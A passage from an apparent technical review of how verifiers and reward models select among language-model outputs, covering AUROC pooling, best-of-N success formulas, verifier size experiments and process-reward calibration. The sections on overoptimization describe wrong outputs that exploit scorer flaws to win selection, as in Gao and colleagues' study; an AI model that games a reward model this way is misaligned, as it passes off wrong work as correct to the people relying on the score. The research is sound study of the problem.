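Here $\lambda$ is the share of correct-incorrect response pairs in which both responses are to the same problem. In the example $\lambda$ is 0.18, so the AUROC of 0.99 between problems gets more weight than the 0.5 within them. Studies usually have one solution per problem, which makes $\lambda$ zero. The AUROC then comes entirely from comparing solutions to different problems, which best-of-N never does. Bulut reconstructed a published method for predicting success from the first few tokens of a solution and obtained a pooled AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens. Within problems, the AUROC was 0.496, which is no better than chance.

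*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) points out that pooling can even reverse the ranking of two methods. A pooled comparison of a small and a large scorer can therefore favour the wrong one. But the gap between the pooled and within-task figures isn't always large. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured 0.79 on pooled data and 0.75 within tasks for a model that scored software patches.

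Good calibration doesn't guarantee good selection either. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) had nine models from 2024, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, write 30 responses to each question and rate their own work. The researchers then used the ratings as weights in a vote over the final answers. After rescaling, a plain yes-or-no verdict had the lowest calibration error, 0.005, compared with 0.030 for P(True). But when one response to a question was correct and another was not, P(True) ranked the correct one higher in 62.3% of cases and the verdict in only 52.2%. A vote among ten responses was as accurate as an unweighted vote among 18.6 when weighted by P(True), but only as accurate as one among 11.1 when weighted by the verdict.

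Newer models show the same weakness when the score is their certainty in their own text. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tested five reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and two Gemma 4 models, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They measured certainty in four ways, and every measure distinguished between questions better than between responses to the same question. For both Qwen3 models, two of the four measures were near or below chance at the second task, so a fourfold increase in size did not remove the weakness. But each model scored only its own responses, so the study doesn't show how a large model would score a small one's work.

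### Success when the scorer accepts or rejects

The benefit of a better scorer is easiest to calculate when the scorer only accepts or rejects solutions. Suppose that each solution is correct with probability $p$, and that the scorer accepts a correct solution with probability $t$ (the true positive rate) and a wrong one with probability $f$ (the false positive rate). The system draws $N$ solutions and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If the scorer rejects them all, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

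A single solution is both correct and accepted with probability $tp$, and both wrong and accepted with probability $f(1-p)$. The scorer therefore accepts it with probability

$$s = tp + f(1-p)$$

If the attempts are independent, the scorer accepts at least one of them with probability $1-(1-s)^N$. An accepted solution is correct with probability $tp/s$, and a random choice among accepted solutions leaves that probability unchanged. Multiplying the two gives the success rate, which Iyengar also derives for mixtures of several generators:

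$$S_N = \frac{tp}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

As $N$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and success approaches the ceiling $tp/s$. By then the generator may have produced a correct solution for almost every problem, but the scorer has also accepted wrong ones, and a random choice among the accepted solutions can pick a wrong one. The rates in the table are illustrative.

| Generator | Scorer | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | Ceiling |
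|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, p = 0.3 | Small, t = 0.8, f = 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Weak, p = 0.3 | Large, t = 0.9, f = 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Strong, p = 0.8 | Small, t = 0.95, f = 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Strong, p = 0.8 | Large, t = 0.95, f = 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With the weak generator, the large scorer adds 14 percentage points at $N=4$ and 20 at the ceiling. With the strong generator, whose errors look plausible to both scorers, it adds only about two points. Writing the ceiling as odds shows why:

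$$\frac{\text{ceiling}}{1-\text{ceiling}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

The scorer affects the ceiling only through the ratio $t/f$. The large scorer raises this ratio from 2 to 4.5 for the weak generator but only from 1.19 to 1.36 for the strong one. To raise the strong generator's ceiling to 0.95 with $t$ unchanged, a scorer would have to reject four out of five plausible errors ($f = 0.2$).

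Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, find that the loss from an imperfect scorer depends on the difference $t-f$. If the system may keep sampling until the scorer accepts a solution, their result is equivalent to

$$\frac{tp}{s} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{s}$$

The left side is the gain over submitting the generator's first attempt. It is zero when the scorer accepts right and wrong solutions equally often, and small when the generator is nearly always right. It is also small when the generator is nearly always wrong, unless the scorer accepts very few wrong solutions. Otherwise, the $s$ in the denominator stays well above $p$.

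The $N=1$ column shows that filtering a single attempt lowers the success rate. Without filtering, the attempt would succeed with probability 0.3 or 0.8, but every scorer in the table rejects some correct solutions, and there is no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar saw the same effect with a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. Filtering one attempt per issue through a model that scored patches reduced the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

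False acceptances matter little when $N$ is small. They lower the success rate by at most $Nf$ compared with a scorer that has the same $t$ and no false acceptances. With $f=0.01$ and four samples, the loss is at most four percentage points, so a trial at small $N$ barely tests the false acceptance rate, which limits the success rate at large $N$.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using averages in it can be badly misleading. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that success rate, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution for 96% of them. Using the measured rate for each problem, Iyengar calculates that the share is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

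### Keeping the highest score

Most best-of-N systems keep the solution with the highest score instead of choosing at random among the acceptable ones. This can be much better or worse, depending on how often the solutions with the very highest scores are correct. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROC-N-Reroll*, work this out from the scorer's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate $T$ against the false positive rate $F$ as the acceptance threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under this curve is the AUROC. They prove that, for a given problem, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on $p$ and this curve:

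$$A_N = 1-(1-p)\,N\int_0^1\big[(1-p)(1-F)+p(1-T(F))\big]^{N-1}\,dF$$

The bracket is the probability that another solution scores below the threshold at which the false positive rate is $F$. The system submits a wrong solution when the other $N-1$ solutions all score below it. Adding up the probability of this over every threshold at which the wrong solution could score gives the probability of an error, which the formula subtracts from 1.

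For two candidates the formula reduces to $A_2 = p^2+2p(1-p)\times\text{AUROC}$. As $N$ grows, only the steepness of the curve at its strict end matters. If $T'(0)$ is the slope there, accuracy approaches

$$A_\infty = \frac{T'(0)\,p}{T'(0)\,p+(1-p)}$$

This is the earlier ceiling with $t/f$ replaced by its value among the highest-scoring solutions. Two scorers with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently. In an invented example with $p=0.3$, two scorers give only a yes or a no, and the system breaks ties at random. The strict scorer accepts 60% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, while the lenient scorer accepts 90% and 40%. Both have an AUROC of 0.75.

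| Accuracy (invented rates) | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scorer | 30.0% | 40.5% | 54.3% | 71.4% | 72.0% |
| Lenient scorer | 30.0% | 40.5% | 47.4% | 49.1% | 49.1% |

A larger model that accepted 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones would have an AUROC of 0.80, higher than either of the other two scorers. It would select better than the strict scorer from two or three candidates but worse from four or more, and its selection accuracy would approach 56% as $N$ grows. A rise in AUROC with model size is therefore not enough to predict better selection at large $N$.

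The same curve determines the accuracy of rejection sampling, which draws solutions until one scores above a threshold. Its accuracy is $tp/s$ at that threshold, and it needs $1/s$ solutions on average. Dorner and colleagues prove that, when the ROC curve is concave (its slope never increases from the strict end to the lenient end), rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of solutions. With unlimited sampling the two methods reach the same accuracy, so switching between them cannot make up for a scorer that fails to separate correct from incorrect solutions among those it scores highest.

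The result also means nobody can safely predict accuracy at large $N$ from tests at small $N$. For any imperfect scorer tested with up to $n$ candidates, some other scorers have almost the same accuracy up to $n$, but their accuracy goes to 0 or 1 as $N$ grows. Assuming a concave curve rules out a decline but sets no useful upper limit. A test with few candidates seldom includes the rare solutions with extreme scores, which decide the outcome when there are hundreds of candidates.

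Dorner and colleagues observed this with scorers of different sizes. Qwen3-1.7B wrote solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B each wrote out a check and gave a grade from 0 to 10, averaged over five tries. The two scorers selected equally well when the number of candidates, $N$, was small, and differed only as $N$ grew. A designer who compared them with two or three candidates could have concluded that an eightfold difference in size had no effect on selection.

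### Measured scorers and the success formula

Iyengar avoids the extrapolation problem by measuring a scorer's error rates on a labelled pilot, typically of 8 to 64 solutions per task, and putting them into the success formula. He tested this on public data from seven benchmarks, mostly with generators from 2024 or earlier. With simulated scorers and a pilot of 32 solutions per task, his forecasts for up to 8,192 solutions were off by 1.9 percentage points on average. A power law fitted to the pilot results was off by 7.6 points because it kept predicting growth after success had reached its ceiling. For systems that kept the solution a real patch scorer rated highest, the power law did better, with an error of 1.6 points compared with 3.3 for Iyengar's method. This may be because a small pilot contains few of the top-scoring solutions that matter in that case.

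A majority vote among several scorers can raise or lower $t$ and $f$ together, and the formula also shows when such a vote helps. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight language models on solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, going from one randomly chosen verdict to a majority of nine raised $t$ from 0.931 to 0.955 and $f$ from 0.507 to 0.534. The ratio $t/f$ fell slightly, and success changed by no more than 0.3 points. A third of the wrong answers had each been accepted by at least six of the eight models, and a majority vote does not correct errors that most of the voters share.

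On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote multiplied $f$ by 0.75 and $t$ by 1.07, and success with 64 solutions rose by 4.8 points. When Iyengar used rates averaged over all questions, the formula predicted a gain of 10 points, which was too high because the models' error rates varied with difficulty. With separate rates for each question, it predicted 4.6 points. *Variation in Verification* (2025) also found that $t$ depends on difficulty, but it found no systematic effect on $f$.

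The best selection method also varies with the task. On MATH-500, choosing the solution scored highest by Weaver, a system that combines many weak scorers, gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for verdict-based methods. On GPQA it gave about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single verdict. A scorer's rates also may not hold for a new generator. Of 19 reward models (models trained to rate responses), 16 accepted more wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama than from the 8-billion-parameter version at a fixed threshold. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset each threshold to accept 90% of each generator's correct answers. The stronger generator had received higher scores for both right and wrong answers, which changes which answers are accepted but not necessarily how its solutions rank.

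### When more candidates make the choice worse

Additional candidates eventually reduce accuracy when some wrong solutions score higher than almost all correct ones. In the examples so far, they only stopped helping. Suppose that 1% of wrong solutions, or 0.7% of all solutions, exploit a flaw in the large scorer from the first table ($p=0.3$, $t=0.9$, $f=0.2$) and score higher than any other solution. The accuracy of best-of-N rises from 30% to 62% at $N=8$, then falls to 33% at $N=100$ and 4% at $N=400$, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an exploit. The flaw barely changes the scorer's AUROC.

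Dorner and colleagues prove that, when every solution is either right or wrong, best-of-N can get worse with more candidates only if the ROC curve is not concave, as in this example. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI saw such a decline in 2021 when their verifier chose among more than 400 solutions.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how the decline depends on the size of the scorer. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two responses the gold model scored higher. A 1.2-billion-parameter model wrote $n$ responses, and the proxy selected the one it scored highest.

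As $n$ grew, the gold score of the selected response first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted it with

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection moves the output away from the generator's usual responses. The peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and has height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Since $d$ depends on the logarithm of $n$, it increases slowly, from 2.4 at $n=1{,}000$ to 3.2 at $n=60{,}000$. The researchers chose the formula using data up to 1,000 responses and then confirmed its prediction at 60,000.

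Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and larger proxies reached higher gold scores. A larger proxy could therefore raise the peak without removing the decline. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. With more data than that, larger proxies generally improved faster. There was weak evidence that two proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust under selection, whatever their size. The proxies were GPT-3-era models that rated responses to general instructions, so the numbers don't carry over to checking mathematics.

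Gao and colleagues also considered whether random error in the proxy could explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, selecting for a high proxy score selects equally for quality and noise, so only half of the apparent gain is real. But the real gain still grows as the proxy score rises, so a decline must come from another kind of error, such as flaws that give a few poor responses exceptionally high scores.

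Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and selection was from up to 8,192 responses. They varied the number of training comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the largest possible gain is proportional to

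$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

up to constants, where $K=d^2$ measures the amount of selection. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, extra candidates cannot raise the gain, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to choose among so many. The measured peak gains grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$ at all three sizes. For the smallest proxy, however, $\log M$ itself fitted about equally well.

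The theory's limit applies even to an ideal scorer that learns only from the comparisons. A pretrained model also uses what it learned from other text, which the theory leaves out, and a larger scorer could have an advantage there. Either way, the growth is slow. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 500, the full range of the experiment, increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

### Errors over a chain of choices

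Best-of-N makes one choice per problem, but guided search makes one at every step. Suppose a search keeps a single unfinished solution and, at each of $H$ steps, the scorer has probability $e$ of choosing a continuation that can no longer succeed. The probability that the solution is still on a workable path at the end is $(1-e)^H$. Over 20 steps this is 36% for $e=0.05$ and 67% for $e=0.02$. A three-point improvement in each choice raises the final probability by 31 points, so a better scorer can help much more in guided search than in best-of-N. These illustrative figures assume equally difficult choices and no recovery from a mistake. Keeping several branches helps if at least one workable branch survives each round.

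Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* that verifier-guided search often discards workable branches. They compared beam search with independent sampling, using 7-billion-parameter generators and scorers built from the same models. They counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was correct. On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model led by more than 20 points with one finished solution, but it was behind with 16 and trailed by about 5 points with 32. On the harder MATH problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points with 32 solutions.

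To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed each unfinished solution several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In searches guided by a scorer trained to predict eventual success, 77% to 89% of failures occurred because the scorer discarded every valid candidate in a round. The rest occurred because the generator had produced no valid candidate. Most of the failures caused by the scorer happened when valid candidates were rare, so guidance worked worst on the hard problems for which it would be most useful.

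Choosing candidates partly at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, raised the share of rounds with a surviving valid candidate by 1.6 to 11.8 points. On MATH the gain was largest when the scores had the least influence, which suggests that the scorer ranked candidates poorly. The comparison does favour independent sampling, because it leaves out the step of choosing which of the 32 solutions to submit. Yu and colleagues did not vary the scorer's size either, but they note that larger scorers might reduce the failures.

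A search can fail even when every score is within a factor of two of the true value. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the generator writes a random string of zeros and ones and the reward is the share of ones. The ideal sampling procedure would produce about 73% ones. The scorer lags by one step, so its value for each unfinished string ignores the latest digit. A 0 and a 1 therefore get the same score at every step. The output is as random as it would be without a scorer, even though each score shows whether the previous digit was a good choice.

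Score errors also matter more when the search relies more heavily on the scores. When a system weights solutions by the score raised to a power $\alpha$, as in the method of Fadeeva and colleagues, an error of at most $\delta$ in the log score can change a solution's weight by a factor of up to $e^{\alpha\delta}$. For $\delta=0.2$, this factor is 1.22 at $\alpha=1$ and 2.72 at $\alpha=5$. A more accurate scorer justifies a higher power, because a high power mostly amplifies errors when the scorer is poor.

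Rohatgi and colleagues propose a search that can backtrack. At each point, it either adds a step or deletes the last one, with probabilities based on the generator and the scores, so it can undo an earlier choice in response to a later score. They prove that, for a broad class of scoring errors, the quality of the result no longer deteriorates with the length of the text. In their experiments, which included bracket sequences and Python test cases, the method followed the intended distribution more closely than simpler forms of guided sampling. Backtracking is therefore an alternative to a larger scorer when the errors come from late or slightly distorted scores, but it takes additional steps and still relies on scores that contain the missing information.

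## What happens when trained verifiers are made larger?

A trained verifier learns from examples of correct and incorrect work, so its score relates directly to correctness. Two experiments on the same benchmark had opposite results on whether adding parameters to the verifier helps more than adding them to the generator. The reasons for this difference help explain how size affects a verifier.

### From labels to probabilities

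Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set the pattern for most later work in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They introduced GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Working with GPT-3 models, mainly at 6 and 175 billion parameters, they trained a generator on the training problems for two passes, then sampled 100 solutions to each problem from it. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right and trained a verifier on the labelled solutions. Some labels are misleading because a solution can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

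The usual loss for this training is cross-entropy. If $y$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and the verifier outputs $p$, the loss is

$$-\big[y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\big]$$

This is log loss applied to a verdict rather than the next token. Its average is also lowest when $p$ equals the true frequency, here the share $q$ of correct solutions among those the verifier cannot distinguish, so the output can be read as a probability. Cobbe and colleagues instead used the squared error $(p-y)^2$, whose average, $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, is also lowest at $p=q$. They found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

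A verifier's score can be read as the probability that a solution is correct only for the mixture of solutions in its training data. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the generative verifiers, always trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a solution from a balanced mixture is correct. If the verifier scores solutions from a generator that is right only 10% of the time, and the solutions otherwise resemble the training data, the odds fall to $4\times\tfrac{1}{9}=0.44$, a probability of 0.31. This correction preserves the order of the scores, so the verifier would still choose the same solution.

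A process reward model applies the same loss at each step. To predict correctness, Fadeeva and colleagues label every step before the first error 1 and the first wrong step 0, and ignore later steps. The output is then the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, which justifies multiplying the step scores. To predict success, they label each step with the fraction of ten continuations that reach the right answer, and the loss is lowest when the output equals that fraction.

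Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to make a prediction after every token, although its only label was whether the final answer was right. It learned more slowly than a verifier that scored only the finished solution, but it ended up better. The solution-only verifier soon began to overfit. They suggest that predicting at every token encourages the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising correct answers.

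### Two experiments on school mathematics

In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, a 6-billion-parameter generator produced 100 solutions and a verifier of the same size chose among them. This slightly outperformed a single answer from a 175-billion-parameter generator, which is about thirty times larger. Verification began to help with fewer training problems when the generator and verifier both had 175 billion parameters, but because both sizes changed, this comparison does not isolate the effect of verifier size.

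"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (Cobbe et al., 2021) varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier, and verification remained effective even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. The paper suggests that verifiers may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking a solution thoroughly. For instance, a verifier might lower its score when a solution ignores one of the numbers in the problem. It could do that without being able to solve the problem, so extra size would add little.

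Two years later, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) found the opposite order in *TinyGSM*, using much smaller models. They trained the generators on 12.3 million synthetic problems with Python solutions, all written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They then trained the verifiers on 48 of the generators' solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and at test time the verifier chose among 48 solutions to each problem.

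| GSM8K accuracy | 125M generator | 350M generator | 1.3B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier, one solution | 63.1% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| 125M verifier | 68.9% | 68.8% | 71.7% |
| 350M verifier | 67.3% | 71.3% | 78.3% |
| 1.3B verifier | 76.1% | 79.2% | 81.5% |

The smallest generator with the largest verifier reached 76.1%, compared with 71.7% for the largest generator with the smallest verifier. Liu and colleagues concluded that extra parameters may help more in the verifier than in the generator, which surprised them because checking seems easier than solving.

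The other pairs in the table give this conclusion less support. With models of 125 and 350 million parameters, a larger verifier gives 67.3% and a larger generator gives 68.8%. With 350 million and 1.3 billion, the figures are 79.2% and 78.3%. The standard error of such a difference is about two points, so only the 4.4-point gap for the 125-million/1.3-billion pair stands out. Liu and colleagues also tested the systems on SVAMP, a set of 1,000 arithmetic problems with deliberately varied wording. There, accuracy with the larger verifier was 5.4 points lower than with the larger generator for the 125/350-million pair, 6.7 points higher for the 350-million/1.3-billion pair, and only 1.9 points higher for the 125-million/1.3-billion pair.

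The 1.3-billion-parameter verifier outperformed the 350-million-parameter one with every generator on both benchmarks, by 3.2 to 10.3 points. Going from 125 to 350 million parameters added an average of 2.5 points on GSM8K and almost nothing on SVAMP. The gains from increasing verifier size therefore grew over this range.

### Why the order changed

Increasing the generator's size improved accuracy by very different amounts in the two experiments. Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter generator solved 20.6% of the problems. They estimated that reaching 80% would take $10^{16}$ parameters if accuracy kept rising linearly with the logarithm of size. On that trend, the 175-billion-parameter model would solve about 35%, or 14 points more than the smaller model. Liu and colleagues' generators gained only 5.1 points from a tenfold increase in size.

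The earlier formula for a verifier that accepts or rejects solutions allows a rough comparison between enlarging the generator and enlarging the verifier. With many candidates, the odds of submitting a correct solution approach $\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}$. A larger generator raises the first factor, its odds of being right, and a larger verifier raises the second, the ratio of its true to its false positive rate. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, raising the generator's accuracy from 20.6% to about 35% doubles the first factor. In *TinyGSM*, raising it from 63.1% to 68.2% multiplies that factor by only 1.25, while replacing the smallest verifier with the largest multiplied the odds of a correct result by 1.4 to 1.7. This verifier gain is larger than the generator gain in *TinyGSM* but smaller than the one in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment.

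However, the earlier experiment increased size about 29-fold, not tenfold. For each tenfold increase, its generators' odds grew by a factor of about 1.6, which is within the range that *TinyGSM* found for verifiers. If verifiers had kept improving at that rate between 6 and 175 billion parameters, the two arrangements would have performed about equally. The arrangement with the large generator performed clearly better, so verifiers probably gain less from size in that range than around one billion parameters. This calculation is rough because it uses average accuracies and both systems kept the highest-scoring solution.

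The training data help to explain why Liu and colleagues' generators gained so little. They imitated unchecked solutions from GPT-3.5, which itself solves 77.4% of GSM8K, and the last third of this synthetic data raised accuracy only slightly. The verifiers learned from known answers, so GPT-3.5's mistakes did not limit them in the same way, and the best generator-verifier pair outperformed GPT-3.5. More varied training data also helped the verifier. Including solutions from three stages of the generator's training, instead of one, raised the best pair's accuracy from 78.9% to 81.5%. That 2.6-point gain is close to the 3.2 points gained by enlarging the same generator's verifier from 350 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

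The use of Python is a less convincing explanation. A program leaves the arithmetic to the computer, but Cobbe and colleagues' models also used a calculator. Code may still be easier to check than prose, though neither experiment varied only the format.

Liu and colleagues also suspected that their verifier relied on heuristics, namely patterns peculiar to the generator's writing. In one of their examples, it scored the finished program correctly, but its scores partway through bore little relation to where the program was right or wrong. What the verifier learned still carried over to a larger generator in the same family. A 350-million-parameter verifier trained on solutions from a generator of its own size brought the 1.3-billion-parameter generator to 78.1%, compared with 78.3% when trained on the larger generator's own solutions.

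Cobbe and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter verifier became less accurate when it chose among more than 400 solutions. They attribute the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which would also fit a reliance on heuristics. Taking a majority vote among the highest-ranked solutions gave better results. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. They did not report the same test with a 175-billion-parameter verifier, so it is unknown whether a larger one would have delayed the decline.

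### Process reward models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of sizes in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*. They trained process reward models from seven Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and used them all with the same generator. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose quickly over the smaller sizes and more slowly over the larger ones. Together with *TinyGSM*, this suggests that enlarging a verifier from a few hundred million to a few billion parameters helps a great deal, and that each further increase helps less.

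Some of the flattening may come from the generator. In the Qwen team's tests with eight solutions per problem, even a perfect scorer would have beaten a majority vote by only 8.5 points. With such a limit, accuracy must level off even if larger verifiers keep getting better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Comparing AUROC within problems across verifier sizes would show whether they do.

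Chen and colleagues also found that training data mattered. They compared 400,000 examples from each of three sources: PRM800K, which has human labels; Math-Shepherd, which has automatic labels; and their own filtered combination, which keeps only steps where several language models agreed on where the error was. The combination gave the best selection at every number of candidates. Since all three sets were the same size, the advantage must come from the quality or variety of the examples. The gap between the two 7-billion-parameter process reward models on ProcessBench also suggests that training data matters.

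Training length can also distort a comparison of sizes. In Chen and colleagues' training runs, accuracy stayed flat at first, then jumped, then rose slowly. If models of different sizes make the jump at different times, a comparison after too few steps could exaggerate or hide the effect of size.

One of their 72-billion-parameter verifiers, trained only on mathematics, selected programs about as well as another trained on code. The mathematics-trained verifier's advantage over a majority vote shrank as the generators improved. Averaged over four programming benchmarks, it was 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter generator and 2.4 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. With QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, it was 1.1 points, although that test used four candidates instead of eight.

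### Verifiers that write out their checks

The verifiers discussed so far read a solution and output a number. Zhang and colleagues report that generative verifiers, which write out a check of the solution, gain more from added parameters. This is probably because the written check repeats the solution's calculations, so it can draw on the problem-solving ability of larger models.

Their training examples consist of a problem, a solution, a written check and a final "Yes" or "No". For school mathematics, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks by comparing each solution with one that reached the right answer, and the researchers kept the checks that ended in the right verdict. The comparison was important because a model that guesses is right half the time, so filtering by verdict alone leaves many poor checks. The verifier had no such solution to compare against.

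A 9-billion-parameter verifier built on Gemma 2 chose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, raising Gemini's GSM8K accuracy from 73% to 93.4%. It selected better than Gemini 1.0 Pro did when simply asked to judge. Google has not published Gemini's size, but the result shows that a trained verifier can judge solutions better than the model whose checks it learned from.

Training on school problems also raised accuracy on the harder MATH problems from 28% to 44.6%. One MATH solution contained a mistake in simplifying the equation of a line. A conventional verifier with the same school-level training scored it 0.827. The generative verifier scored it 0.438, which is correctly below 0.5 but far from certain. That score is an average over 32 written checks, so Zhang and colleagues' 2024 results combine the benefit of a larger verifier with that of extra checking.

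### A large verifier and a very small one

Fadeeva and colleagues also tested ReProbe, a much smaller verifier. It is a two-layer network with 15 to 19 million parameters that reads the generator's internal activations instead of the text. They used ReProbe and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model to guide the same 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, with their method of accepting steps at random according to the scores. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a majority vote among 25 unguided solutions. Both verifiers ran at the study's strictest setting.

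| Benchmark | 7B process reward model | ReProbe |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | +4.1 | about +1.4 |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | +6.7 | +2.1 |
| ScienceQA | +6.2 | −3.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | +7.8 | −2.7 |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | +6.5 | +5.6 |
| Average | +6.3 | +0.7 |

The larger verifier was better on every benchmark, though only slightly on the 100 logic puzzles. The two differ in more than size, because ReProbe can use only the information in the generator's activations, whereas the process reward model also has what it learned in its own training. The result is still evidence against replacing a full verifier with a small probe, at least when the generator is this weak.

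However, the probe needs far less computation. Fadeeva and colleagues estimate the computation for one MATH problem by counting two operations per parameter for every token a model processes. At a slightly less strict setting, guidance by the process reward model takes 290 trillion operations and guidance by ReProbe takes 35 trillion. An unguided vote among 25 solutions takes 48 trillion. Reading in parallel saves time for a large verifier but does not remove these operations.

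When computation is limited, generating more solutions can improve accuracy more than scoring them with a verifier. A vote among five solutions, weighted by the process reward model's scores, took 52 trillion operations and averaged 54.5% over the five benchmarks. An unweighted vote among 25 solutions took 45 trillion and averaged 56.2%. Weighting the 25-solution vote by the model's scores raised the average to 59.4% but took 253 trillion operations.

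The seven-billion-parameter process reward model was also unreliable outside mathematics. Compared with a single unguided solution, an ordinary beam search guided only by the model's judgements of step correctness raised accuracy on MATH from 70.6% to 77.4% but lowered it on ScienceQA from 56.0% to 44.8%. In a smaller test of 100 questions per benchmark, this kind of search got worse on ScienceQA once it kept about three or more unfinished solutions. Poor guidance on unfamiliar material does most harm when the search follows it strictly. The same verifier improved ScienceQA results in the table, where the method also used predictions of eventual success and chose steps partly at random.

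### Calibration of process reward models

Park and colleagues measured how well the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model matched the real chance that an unfinished solution would reach the right answer. They had six generators continue unfinished solutions eight times each and compared the share of right answers with the score.

| Generator | MATH-500: first-attempt accuracy | MATH-500: calibration error | AIME: first-attempt accuracy | AIME: calibration error |
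|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 | 2.7% | 0.28 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 | 7.8% | 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 9.3% | 0.40 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 14.1% | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 8.9% | 0.35 |

On MATH-500, the error is largest for the weakest generators, as one would expect if the scores fit solutions that succeed more often. On AIME, the order is nearly reversed, and the error is largest for the two R1 models, which learned to write long reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. One possible reason is that their wrong solutions look more competent than those of a small Llama model. Of the 0.414 squared error for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, 0.402 came from scores that were too high.

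Such errors matter when a system uses the scores to decide how many solutions to generate. On MATH-500, the original scores were so inflated that the system generated only about one solution per problem, whichever model it used. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy therefore stayed at 22.8%, although it could reach 47.6% with 64 solutions. After Park and colleagues corrected the scores, the system generated 41 solutions on average and accuracy rose to 46.2%.

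Better-calibrated verifiers did not always select better solutions, even among verifiers of the same size. ReasonEval, another 7-billion-parameter process reward model, was fairly well calibrated from the start. But when it chose among 64 solutions by Qwen-2.5-7B to MATH-500 problems, accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 79.9% for a single attempt. The Qwen process reward model was less well calibrated but raised accuracy to 85.4%.

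Park and colleagues corrected the scores by training the process reward model further on the generators' measured success rates. The retrained model gave low, middle and high estimates, so a cautious system could use the low one. The extra training reduced the calibration error for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME from 0.51 to 0.07. Simple rescaling worked for some weak generators, whose scores were too high throughout, but usually failed on AIME.

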